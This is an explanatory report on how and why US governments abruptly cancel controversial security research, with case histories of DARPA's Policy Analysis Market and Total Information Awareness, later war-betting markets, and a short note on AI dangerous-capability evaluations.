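# Why controversial government security research programs are abruptly cancelled

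## What does it mean for a government to cancel a research program abruptly?

A government cancels a research program abruptly when officials end it outside its normal review cycle, usually soon after a controversy or an accident. Governments fund security research on weapons, surveillance, disease and, more recently, artificial intelligence to protect their countries from attack. In the United States, the Defense Department alone had $143.7 billion for research, development and testing in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Most of this work attracts little public attention, and officials only occasionally cancel a program abruptly.

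A program's cost and intrusiveness are poor guides to whether it will be cancelled. In July 2003 the Pentagon dropped the Policy Analysis Market, an experimental market in contracts on political events in the Middle East, about a day after two senators denounced it. The program cost a few million dollars at most; Euromoney's *Killer futures die a death* reported that its owners claimed to have spent $600,000. The same Pentagon office sponsored much larger and far more intrusive surveillance research, parts of which continued in secret after Congress had publicly abolished it. Research that makes pathogens more transmissible has lost government funding more than once and later regained it.

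How abruptly a government can cancel a program depends partly on how the program is funded and authorized. An agency can end a program within hours if it runs on a single contract at the agency's discretion, but not if Congress has ordered the program by name.

### Where a program gets its authority and its money

In principle, Congress first passes an authorization, which the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* defines as any statutory provision that sets out the government's authority to act. It then passes an appropriation, which lets an agency commit the government to payments and draw the money from the Treasury for a particular purpose. House and Senate rules set this order, but Congress often ignores it. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff 2020) cites an official estimate that in fiscal 2020 Congress appropriated $332 billion connected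 with 1,046 expired authorizations. A program can therefore continue after its authorization lapses, but it is unlikely to continue without an appropriation or another legal source of money.

Each paragraph of a yearly spending law generally covers one budget account and provides a lump sum for a whole group of activities (Streeter 2007, *Appropriations Bills*). The law seldom mentions a project costing a few million dollars, so someone inside the agency chooses it.

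The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, has an unusual amount of this discretion. It is the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research and dates from 1958, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). DARPA says its director and deputy director approve each new program and review ongoing ones. The programs are short by design. They last three to five years on average, and DARPA's *Our Research* explains that the agency then shifts the resources to other priorities. Programs at DARPA therefore end routinely, and an ending is abrupt when someone cuts a program off early for reasons that the agency's own reviews had not raised.

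Finally, the money leaves the agency, mostly through contracts and grants. The government uses contracts to buy work and grants to support work that others carry out for a public purpose. Both create an obligation, a commitment that the government is legally liable to pay. Federal contracts commonly include a right of "termination for convenience", which lets the agency end the work without accusing the contractor of any failure. The agency then pays the contractor for work already done. Grants have allowed termination only on narrower terms, and the Trump administration has been trying to change that.

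### Who can stop a program, and how fast

The quickest way to cancel a program is by order of a secretary, deputy secretary or agency director, who can decide alone and within hours. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, learned of the Policy Analysis Market from a newspaper on his way to a Senate hearing and told the senators there that the program would be terminated. DARPA followed on July 29 with a press release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), named after the research program behind the market. The agency announced in the release that the related small-business project would be "terminated for convenience, effective immediately."

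The same officials or their successors can reverse the cancellation as easily as it was ordered if the account still has money, but the program's staff have usually left. DARPA's program managers and support teams typically move on when a program concludes, so restarting one a year later is close to founding a new program.

The law limits what a department head can do. The Impoundment Control Act restricts the executive branch from withholding money that Congress has provided, and Stiff finds support in Supreme Court cases for the view that officials must commit funds when Congress requires it. Neither limit does much to protect a small project funded from a lump sum, because an agency that spends the money on something else in the same account has not withheld it. DARPA's director promised in 2003 that the market's resources would go to "other more fruitful pursuits".

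Further down the hierarchy, a contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) can issue a stop-work order. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, as published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the officer may do this in writing at any time, and the contractor must comply immediately. The order lasts 90 days, during which the officer must either cancel it or terminate the work. Under the same regulation's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*, extending an order requires the contractor's agreement, and lifting one requires the same approvals as issuing it.

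Agencies sometimes miss the deadline. Inside Government Contracts' *Stop Work Means Stop Work Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes how the Air Force halted a supply contract with a company called Wolverine, then let the 90 days run out without cancelling the order, extending it or ending the contract. Wolverine went back to work. An agency that wants work under this clause to stay stopped has to make a second decision before the 90 days end.

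An agency may terminate a grant under the terms of the award, including, where the law allows, when the grant "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", according to the eCFR. The agency makes the decision itself and can act as fast as it can send a notice. The agency or a judge can reverse the termination. The second Trump administration has used these terms heavily. It has ended billions of dollars' worth of grants, often because, it said, they did not fit its policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Courts blocked some of the terminations.

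On May 29, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies and departments proposed a wider rule that would let an agency end a grant whenever it judged that doing so was in the agency's interest. The agency could also suspend a grant, for up to 90 days according to *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion, New Compliance Mandates*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. If the rule takes effect, a university laboratory's grant will be much closer to a defense contract in how easily the government can cancel it.

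That proposal began with Executive Order 14332, from August 2025, which directed OMB to revise the grant rules so that all discretionary grants would permit termination for convenience, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. OMB took until the following May to publish a draft, and Congress then blocked it. A president can instruct every agency at once by signing an order, but officials must then find a lawful way to carry it out. Agencies that already have the power to terminate grants can act on an order within days. The same president or a later one can revoke the order, and a court can stop agencies from acting on it.

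Congress's main tool is the appropriations provision, often called a rider, which is a clause in a yearly spending law that forbids or sets conditions on the use of money for a named purpose. Both chambers have to pass the law and the president has to sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto, so it usually takes months. The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, recalls that the Senate, but not the House, had already voted that summer to cut off funding for the office behind it. The law was not final until September 30, two months after the Pentagon had cancelled the market in a day.

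A provision is slow but has force, because the Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing money in breach of such a limit. Congress can also be very specific. One of Streeter's examples is a fiscal 1998 provision that barred field tests of a national education test and ordered three National Academy of Sciences studies of related questions.

A yearly spending law provides money for a particular fiscal year, so these bans are presumed to last only that year unless the text makes them permanent, for instance with the word "hereafter". Supporters may therefore have to win a new vote every year to keep a ban in place. The clause blocking the grants rule is even shorter-lived. Section 157 of the current stopgap spending law, which govinfo reproduces from the Congressional Record of September 1, 2026, bars OMB from issuing the rule through December 11, 2026. The law passed by 90 votes to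 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to the American Public Power Association, a utilities' group, but that support does not extend the block. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, from the biologists' association AIBS, warns that nothing will prevent OMB from finalizing the rule after December 11 unless Congress renews the block.

A funding pause stops money for a whole class of research. Officials announce it as temporary and tie it to a review or a new policy. The White House or the funding agency decides whether to impose one. Officials can stop new awards the same day, but to stop work already under way they need one of the contract or grant powers above, or the researchers' cooperation. The pause ends when officials finish the review or publish the policy, which may take a long time. A stop-work order requires a decision within 90 days,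 but a pause has a deadline only if someone sets one. The best-known pauses concern gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversy is over research that makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful.

### What "cancelled" can mean

An abrupt cancellation can lead to quite different results. A program has ended if the work stops and nobody else in government takes it up. It is paused if the money has stopped but officials have named a condition for its return. It is narrowed if officials keep only some of the projects or allow only some uses of the results. It is relocated if the work continues in another agency, often under a new name or in secret.

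The fifth outcome is harder to spot because the program keeps its staff and budget, but officials restrict what it may publish or put it under new control. Few people would call this a cancellation, though it may have much the same effect on anyone who relied on the program's findings. The proposed grants rule would allow both kinds of change. Senior appointees would check awards against the president's priorities before agencies issued them, and AIBS objects that the rule would also restrict how research reaches the public.

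One law can produce several outcomes at once. Terrorism Information Awareness, first known as Total Information Awareness, was DARPA's effort to find terrorists by searching large collections of data. In September 2003, Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) quoted Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, as saying, "The lights are out." Section 8131 of the spending law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), forbade spending on the program. In an accompanying statement, negotiators from the two chambers told DARPA to close the responsible Information Awareness Office immediately, but listed four of its projects that could stay at DARPA, including work on wargaming and on processing foreign speech.

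The ban did not cover certain "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism intelligence. For these, the law referred to a classified annex, a secret attachment to a spending law that directs money to programs the public text does not describe. Congress limited the use of these tools to lawful military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Wyden was right about the office, which ended, but a few projects survived in place and another body of work could legally move elsewhere, with restrictions.

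Some of this confusion is probably unavoidable. Reporters write on the day of the decision, when even the people making it may not know what will happen to the staff, the software or the unspent money. Officials under attack also have good reason to choose the word that sounds most final. DARPA put "canceled" in the title of its release on the market, but in the first sentence it announced only that it had withdrawn its own participation, and further down it defended continued research on predicting terrorist acts. It is safer to classify a case by where the money and the people were a year or two later.

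### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Government testing of AI is a newer kind of security research that could also be cancelled abruptly. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. For example, testers might put a text file on an isolated practice computer with a known security flaw and see whether the model can break in and read it.

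Critics can easily make tests of dangerous AI capabilities sound terrible. The testers have to give the model a harmful task, or a safe imitation of one, and a critic can describe that as the government paying to find out whether a machine can help build a weapon. Members of Congress called the Policy Analysis Market "grotesque". The results can also embarrass officials. If the model can do the harmful task, people will ask why the government let a company sell it, and the government may be promoting that same company as a national champion. If the model can't do the task, the program can look like a waste of money. The testers may be unable to publish the details that would justify their work, because those details could help an attacker.

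## Why was the Policy Analysis Market cancelled within a day?

The Pentagon dropped the Policy Analysis Market so quickly mainly because defending it would have been more trouble than it was worth. The project was small, few people in Washington had heard of it, and the Senate had already voted to remove the entire budget of the office that ran it. Examples on the project's website also made the critics' description seem accurate. The critics were wrong about some important details, but nobody corrected them before the decision.

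### How the market would have worked

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so their prices work as forecasts. Each contract in the Policy Analysis Market would have paid $1. If traders will pay 35 cents for a contract on a government falling, they are putting the chance at about 35 percent. Someone who has reason to think the chance is higher can expect to gain by buying, which pushes the price up. According to *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, the economist Hanson's own record of the project, earlier field studies had found that such markets forecast the weather, printer sales, film sales and elections better than rival methods. DARPA wanted to know whether they would also work for national security.

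The market was to cover Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. They would also forecast totals such as world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. That came to about a hundred basic markets. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, would judge afterwards how unstable each country had been. The designers had wanted to cover the whole world, but the firm's price limited them to one region.

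They were most interested in combinations. They wanted traders to be able to say how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect the neighbors, and what it would all do to oil prices. The project's website illustrated the idea with two events, the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy and the survival of the Iraqi regime after a month of war. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduced the example with its made-up prices:

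| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime does not survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy not overthrown | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

A contract on the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy costs 35 cents with no conditions attached. Its price if the Iraqi regime survives is the price of both events together divided by the price of the regime surviving, or 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If the regime does not survive, the price is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. So these traders think the monarchy is six times as likely to be overthrown if the Iraqi regime survives.

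A trader could bet on that conditional forecast directly. She spends 30 cents on one contract that pays if both events happen, and another 30 cents on six-tenths of a contract that pays if the Iraqi regime does not survive. If the regime survives, she gets a dollar if the monarchy falls and nothing if it doesn't. If the regime does not survive, she gets her 60-cent stake back. An official choosing a policy would want many such forecasts, although a gap between two conditional prices does not prove that one event causes the other.

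### The tests and the money

An ordinary exchange has to find a seller for every buyer, which is hard when a few dozen people are spread over a hundred markets and a vast number of combinations. Net Exchange, the small California company that DARPA had hired, ran a simulation as the first trial, in which a dozen students could trade for real money over a few days. They made about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure".

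The team then turned to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price on any combination, so nobody has to wait for a trading partner. In laboratory experiments, the team compared two new combinatorial trading mechanisms with a traditional one. Six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, and the combinatorial market maker gave the most accurate results. (Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 possible joint answers, and since the prices must add up to a dollar, any 255 of them determine the last.) This was good evidence that the mechanism could work with very few traders, but the experiments did not test whether Middle East specialists knew enough about the coming year to make useful forecasts.

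A market maker of this kind loses money on average to well-informed traders, and the sponsor pays the loss in return for the information. The team had budgeted $50,000 for these losses, so it limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars, though Hanson put the limit at $100 in Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future*.

DARPA funded the work through a program for small businesses. It planned to give two firms $100,000 each for six months and then give one of them $750,000 for two more years, with up to $100,000 to cover any gap between the phases. More money became available than expected, and both firms went on to the second phase. By July 2003, one of them, Net Exchange, had spent about two-thirds of its second-phase money. The other, Neoteric Technologies, had not yet chosen its topics.

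Most of the criticism cited a figure of $8 million. This was the amount the president's budget requested for FutureMAP, the wider research program, with $3 million for fiscal 2004 and $5 million for 2005. FutureMAP had just given half a dozen other teams $100,000 each.

### From a call for proposals to a cancellation

The project began in 2000, when Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing program at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets. DARPA called for proposals in May 2001 and chose the two firms that December. During 2002 it placed Foster's program in its new Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral notorious for an earlier scandal. The market now shared a director and a budget line with the surveillance program Total Information Awareness, though it had nothing to do with surveillance itself.

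That mattered in the summer of 2003 because the Senate had voted against the office over privacy concerns about the surveillance work. House and Senate negotiators still had to decide whether the cut would stand, so the market's designers shrank their plans. They would register testers from August 1, start on September 1 with 100 testers who each had $100 to trade, and open to the public on January 1, 2004. The testers were to be Middle East experts from universities and think tanks, according to Schoen's *Pentagon kills ‘terror futures market’*, an MSNBC report from the day of the cancellation.

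The team had started publicizing its website in June. Charles Polk, Net Exchange's president, had built the site and put examples of miscellaneous contracts in the faint background of a sample trading screen. One was on the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and another was on a missile attack by North Korea.

Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, both Democrats, found the site while looking for government waste. On Monday, July 28, they held a press conference (transcribed in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference on a Terror Financing Scheme*, 2003). Dorgan called the project "unbelievably stupid" and Wyden called it a federal betting parlor on atrocities. They had written to the Defense Department demanding that it stop the project, and they threatened to use the spending bill if it refused. Wyden said openly that they acted then because registration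 was days away and they wanted the negotiators to accept the Senate's cut to the whole office.

The Pentagon took down the web page a couple of hours later, according to remarks Dorgan made the next day in Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003). Schoen quotes a DARPA statement from late Monday that defended markets in general as often better than expert opinion, but added that the agency would reconsider the program's promise before spending anything beyond the current fiscal year. Hanson is therefore not quite right that DARPA said nothing in the day between the accusation and the cancellation, though the parts Schoen quotes contain no reply to the charge about terrorism.

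The story was in the newspapers on Tuesday morning. Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, announced the end of the project at a hearing on the reconstruction of Iraq, which opened at 9:33 a.m. according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Iraq* (2003). In the Senate chamber, Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, gave a short speech headed "Trading in Death", which govinfo reproduces, and said he wanted a public apology to the families of the September 11 victims. He and Senator Richard Durbin invited doubters to look at the website, though Durbin noted that the worst items were already gone. Not long afterwards, John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, announced that he had telephoned the program's director and that they had agreed to stop the project.

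So the market had lost the support of the senior Republican on defense as well as the Democrats, and the Pentagon still had a much larger program to protect in the negotiations over the spending bill. The timing suggests that officials saw little to lose in giving up a project that had cost under a million dollars. If they hoped to satisfy the critics, they failed. The same day, in his office's *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), Senator Wyden called the cancellation a step toward shutting down all of Total Information Awareness. Poindexter's resignation and the end of his office soon followed.

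### Were the charges true?

Hanson says the senators falsely accused the team of planning to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The evidence supports him on this narrow point. The planned contracts covered quarterly totals and indices for whole countries. Looney, who taught national security affairs at the Naval Postgraduate School and had no part in the project, agrees that assassinations were not on the official list of likely markets.

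But the senators' examples came from the project's own materials. The sample screen included Arafat and the North Korean missile, and the worked example included the overthrow of Jordan's king. In a report to Congress that May, DARPA had used a biological attack on Israel to explain FutureMAP. On July 29 Dorgan also charged that people could bet on how many American soldiers would die. Hanson's own list of planned forecasts includes American military casualties. The contract concerned a quarterly total, but that would do little to reassure someone who finds such a bet obscene.

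The senators' criticism was weaker about who could take part. Wyden said the website required only a user name and some money, promised that DARPA would not know who the traders were, and mentioned 10,000 traders by January. He asked why terrorists would not join. He also said that he and Dorgan were relying only on the website, which did not describe the smaller test the team was about to run. That test was limited to a hundred invited academics, each given $100 of the project's money, so Al Qaeda was unlikely to get into the market through it. But Wyden's question was a fair one about the public version planned for January.

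Taxpayers would have paid some of the winnings, because a public subsidy would have funded the market maker. The senators missed this fact, which would have helped their case. They told reporters that the government would not pay the winners because the losers would, as in any bet.

Hanson also complains that nobody from Congress asked the team, in that one day, whether the accusations were correct or whether it could cut the offending parts. Wyden said he had written for more details about the office's research, including this project, and never received an answer, though he admitted that he had not discussed the market with DARPA. Both accounts can be true. Removing Arafat from a sample screen would not have harmed the research, and the team had not even settled its list of miscellaneous contracts. But cutting the forecasts of casualties and political collapse would have removed much of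 the market's purpose.

### Would it have been dangerous, or useless?

Daschle argued that the market could give people an incentive to commit terrorism, because investors try to make their investments pay. The size of the bets makes this implausible. A plotter who put the full $100 into an event trading at 5 cents would get at most 2,000 contracts, fewer if his own buying raised the price, and so win no more than $2,000. Looney points out that anyone planning an attack could already make far more by betting against ordinary shares. The American stock market, for example, fell 4.9 percent after the attacks of September 11.

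Polk also argued that a terrorist who bet on his own attack would help the Pentagon, because his purchases would push the price above where everyone else had been trading, and people would ask why. This reply is hard to reconcile with the one about small bets. If the stakes are too low to tempt a terrorist, they are also too low to tempt anyone else who knows a valuable secret. The market as designed could probably have pooled the opinions of experts, but it was much less likely to reveal a plot.

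Wyden also worried that terrorists might trade in order to mislead the authorities. The economist Joseph Stiglitz similarly warned that manipulation could create false security or false alarm, particularly in a market with few participants. The designers had begun laboratory work on manipulation at the start of the project. Later, in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) analyzed a model in which one trader wants to push the price toward a target for reasons of his own. If the other traders know roughly what he wants on average, they allow for it, and it has no effect on the price. If they are unsure of his target, he makes mistakes that a well-informed trader can profit from. This gives more people a reason to become informed, so average accuracy can rise.

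The result shows that manipulation need not ruin a market, but it depends on informed traders gaining enough to make the effort worthwhile. That is doubtful in a market with a hundred participants and a cap of a few tens of dollars.

The doubts about whether the market would have worked at all seem more serious than the fears about terrorists. DARPA had relied on the theory that market prices quickly reflect what traders know. Looney thinks DARPA oversold this theory, and gives an example from the stock market. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly singled out Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investors apparently remembered the earlier accident and sold shares in the company that by then owned Thiokol, driving the price down about 11.7 percent. Attention later turned to foam insulation on fuel tanks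 made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had fallen only about 3 percent.

Looney concludes that such a market would work best for general economic and political conditions, where there is a lot of scattered knowledge, and worst for imminent threats, where there is little. Traders may also avoid betting on a threat such as an assassination, because if a rising price leads officials to protect the leader, the assassination becomes less likely and the people who predicted it lose their money. Looney dismisses this objection because the market was unlikely to offer such contracts. That is a fair defense of this project, but it means accepting that the method has trouble with the events security agencies care about most.

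Some skeptics doubted that there was a working market to cancel. The blogger Daniel (2003) noted in *Hayekian markets reconsidered* that the website consisted of five static pages and that nobody seemed clear about who could trade or how the exchange would settle accounts. In the comments on an Econlib post (2005), a reader listed what a public betting exchange needs, including a legal guarantor, custody of deposits, a tax status and a procedure for disputes. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software in the laboratory, had made good progress on the operational problems, and had been a month from starting with its first hundred users. Net Exchange had delivered other markets as promised, so the small test looks feasible. Opening to the public four months later was a much bigger step, and nobody can say whether the team would have managed it had the program continued.

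Dorgan's moral objection would apply even if the market worked, so none of this refutes it. He asked how Americans would feel if another government sponsored betting on the assassination of an American politician, and how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel about this site. Defenders can reply that an accurate warning might save lives and that oil traders bet on wars every day, but those traders don't act for the US government. A contract on the fall of a friendly king is a diplomatic problem even if its price is accurate, and someone at DARPA should have seen that before the page was published.

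Looney suggested keeping public markets for background conditions and letting government analysts trade on the sensitive questions in private. The designers had considered running the market inside government, but they gave up the idea because moving money between agencies raised legal problems and no single agency was interested enough to take it on. American intelligence agencies later ran forecasting projects of their own.

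### Did better-informed journalists like it more?

According to Meirowitz and Tucker (2004), in *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, newspapers denounced the market on July 29 in the senators' own words, and it was officially cancelled later that day. More favorable articles appeared within a few days, and Hanson set out to measure whether the difference in coverage was related to how much the writers knew.

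According to Econlib's summary of the resulting working paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, independent raters scored 396 pieces of media coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favorable. Hanson then compared the scores with six features that might indicate a better-informed piece. Coverage was more favorable if it mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge, appeared later after the controversy, was longer, was news instead of opinion, or ran in a more prestigious periodical. Scores also varied with how often the periodical came out, and those published less often were apparently more favorable than dailies. Hanson concluded that policy had followed uninformed opinion.

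Hanson had a stake in the dispute because he had designed much of the market and lost the project. Having independent raters score the articles addressed part of that problem, but Hanson chose which features would count as signs of being informed, and several have other explanations. The people with firsthand knowledge were mostly those building the market, so an article that mentioned them was more likely to include their side. Later articles were not necessarily better informed either. One Econlib reader suggested that it takes longer to think of a rationale for a bad idea, and after the market was cancelled, a columnist looking for something new to say had a reason to defend it.

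The study still helps explain why the cancellation happened so quickly. Even if Hanson is wrong about what informed people thought, the more favorable coverage tended to come later, after the project had already been cancelled.

### Betting on war since then

Private companies now run markets much like the ones on Polk's sample screen, but with far more money. Net Exchange had $50,000 to subsidize its entire market. In early 2026, the main bet on the front page of Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, was whether the Iranian regime would fall by June 30. Traders had put more than $5 million into it, according to 404 Media's *With Iran War, Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy Has No Bottom*. On Polymarket's rival Kalshi, traders put $54 million into a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader.

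American and Israeli forces began air strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei. Kalshi is regulated in the United States by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and its staff say it could not list a contract on war, assassination or terrorism. Kalshi had therefore written into its rules that if a leader died, it would settle at the last price before the death, or have a committee decide a fair value, instead of paying the full dollar. InGame reported that this clause kept the contract from counting as a bet on assassination. Traders who had correctly bet on Khamenei's departure were furious.

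Polymarket closed its equivalent market with much less trouble, but newly created accounts there had made $1.2 million on bets around the killing, according to DL News' *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt*. These winnings do not prove that anyone traded on secret plans, but they make the old worry about profiting from foreknowledge a practical one, because the bets can no longer be defended as too small to matter. Within days Polymarket had opened more than a dozen further contracts on the conflict, as Bloomberg's *War Bets Expand on Prediction Markets as DC Backlash Mounts* (2026) reported.

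The critics' arguments were much like Wyden and Dorgan's. Amanda Fischer, a former official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Allyn (2026) of NPR that bets like these were a proxy for war or assassination and that the market should not exist. *Reed and Hickenlooper Urge CFTC to Increase Transparency, Prohibit Wagers on War*, from Senator Reed's office, describes a letter to the CFTC in which the two senators argued that existing law already bars regulated markets from taking bets on wars and assassinations, and that Kalshi had exploited loopholes.

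Because private companies owned these markets, a remark at a hearing could not end them, and the CFTC had to write a rule. PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026) described the proposal it published in June as a crackdown on bets related to war and terrorism. The commission had approved a framework by December 4, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The rule covers contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The commission has a 90-day process for reviewing a contract and can block one that it finds contrary to the public interest, but the rule does not ban all such contracts outright.

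## How was Total Information Awareness ended, and what continued?

Congress ended Total Information Awareness through a clause in a September 2003 spending law, ten months after a newspaper column made the program notorious. The Pentagon had dropped the Policy Analysis Market in a day, but it kept defending this much larger program until Congress withdrew the funding. The law closed John Poindexter's Information Awareness Office at DARPA but let the agency keep research that made up about half of the office's budget. It also authorized intelligence agencies to continue some of the rest, though the research on protecting privacy mostly stopped.

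### What the program was meant to do

The September 11 hijackers had crossed borders, taken flying lessons and bought plane tickets with credit cards. None of this was suspicious by itself, but Poindexter thought software could have spotted the combination. In October 2001 he pitched the idea to DARPA as "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", according to Shane Harris's article *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* in Government Executive.

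Strictly speaking, Total Information Awareness was the project that would combine tools from the office's other projects into one prototype. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes these projects in detail. One of them, Genisys, would let an analyst search many databases at once without knowing where the information was or how each database organized it.

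Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery was the main project on pattern analysis. Its software would find people, places and events in text such as intelligence messages, work out how they were connected, and flag connections that resembled preparations for an attack. Analysts would supply some of the patterns by imagining an attack and working back to the steps it required. Related projects aimed to recognize people from a distance by their faces or their walk, and to detect deliberate misinformation.

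Genoa II was meant to help analysts and officials in different agencies work together on the same problem and compare possible explanations and responses. The office also paid for machine translation, wargaming and early detection of biological attacks.

Finally, Genisys Privacy Protection was supposed to keep analysts from learning more than they should. Teresa Lunt's team at the Palo Alto Research Center was building a "privacy appliance" to sit between the analyst and the data. In Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003), Lunt compared it to a firewall. The Computing Research Association's *“Computer Freedom and Privacy 2004” and Privacy R&D* (2004) explained the design. The companies that owned the databases would run the appliance. It would block queries that could identify someone, including harmless-looking ones that could do so in combination. It would also control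 who could see what, and keep a log that nobody could alter.

Officials and critics gave very different figures for the program's cost. Edward Aldridge, the under secretary of defense responsible for DARPA, said it had $10 million in fiscal 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* explained that this paid only for combining the tools. All the office's research that year, including this work, came to $137.5 million. DARPA's report to Congress again put the narrower figure first, at $53.8 million over three years. The digital rights group EFF (2003) called this misleading because, by its count, all the programs in the report cost about $140 million in fiscal 2003 alone. Each figure was right for what it measured, but quoting the smaller one can't have helped the Pentagon's credibility.

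### Would it have worked?

Nobody knew whether the pattern analysis would work, and the biggest worry was how many innocent people it would flag. The Congressional Research Service imagined a database of a million people, 5,000 of them terrorists, and software that flagged 30 percent of both the terrorists and everyone else. Investigators would have to check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 cases for each one.

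This example was meant to be favorable, but software that flags terrorists and innocent people at the same rate is no better than choosing names at random. If the software instead caught 90 percent of the terrorists and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, investigators would check about 14,450 cases to find 4,500 terrorists. That sounds manageable, but it assumes there are 5,000 terrorists in the database, a figure from an FBI estimate that the government later dismissed. Experts thought there were more likely hundreds. With 500 terrorists in the same database, the better software would flag about 23 people for each terrorist it found, and the ratio would be far worse in a search of the whole population.

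DARPA replied that it would narrow the search for suspects with templates based on past attacks, then apply several methods in turn, rather than simply search everything. That might have worked, but only research could show whether it would.

There was more evidence that the collaboration tools worked. Poindexter said that an Army test of them had produced analyses in a tenth of the usual time. One of Harris's sources, a former official, said the data-sorting tools crashed when researchers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, fed in their own data.

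### Research and deployment

DARPA always described the program as research. It planned to build prototypes and let other agencies decide whether to use them. It told Congress that its experiments used only invented data or intelligence that the government had lawfully collected. Most critics feared that government software would search everyone's credit card and medical records. That would have required a later decision to deploy the system and probably changes in the law.

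However, the research was closer to real use than this suggests. Aldridge had told reporters that if the tools proved useful, the Pentagon would give them to intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The main test site was a working Army intelligence center in Virginia. According to the Congressional Research Service, the tests there included data about Americans that intelligence agencies could already lawfully hold. DARPA's schedule called for applying the technology to "real-world problems" from the first year.

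Harris reported that by August 2003 the test network had 320 users and that interrogators at Guantanamo Bay had used it to look for connections among detainees. So some of the tools were already being used for intelligence work while DARPA still called the whole effort an experiment.

### From a newspaper column to a law

The program was never secret. Poindexter had first wanted to classify it, but the plan changed, partly because an open program would attract more ideas. Technology journalists had covered it without much fuss before November 2002, when William Safire attacked it in the New York Times. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* reprints part of his column, "You Are a Suspect". Safire warned that if Poindexter got the power he wanted, the government would within weeks hold a file of every American's purchases, emails, prescriptions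 and travel. DARPA, however, did not expect to finish the main components until 2007.

The program was easy to attack. Its name sounded threatening, and the office's emblem showed an eye on top of a pyramid looking at the globe. Poindexter had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent money to Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had refused to fund. He was convicted of five felonies in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 1991 because he had testified to Congress under immunity (Center for Public Integrity, 2002).

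DARPA's director, Tony Tether, had anticipated the problem. In a 2007 interview for DARPA, he recalled taking Poindexter along to brief Aldridge because the choice of Poindexter was more sensitive than the program itself. After Safire's column, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld barred Poindexter from speaking in public. The ban may have prevented further embarrassment, but it also silenced the person who could best explain the program.

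Congress began with a fairly mild measure. In February 2003 it passed an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that required a detailed report by May 20 but let research continue in the meantime. If the report did not arrive, funding would stop unless the president certified that producing it was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security. The amendment also required specific approval from Congress before anyone deployed the tools or transferred them to another agency, except for military operations abroad or foreign intelligence on people who were not Americans.

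DARPA delivered the report on the last day and used it to rename the program Terrorism Information Awareness. DARPA said the old name had made some people think the system was for compiling dossiers on US citizens. The research did not change, and the new name did not reassure critics.

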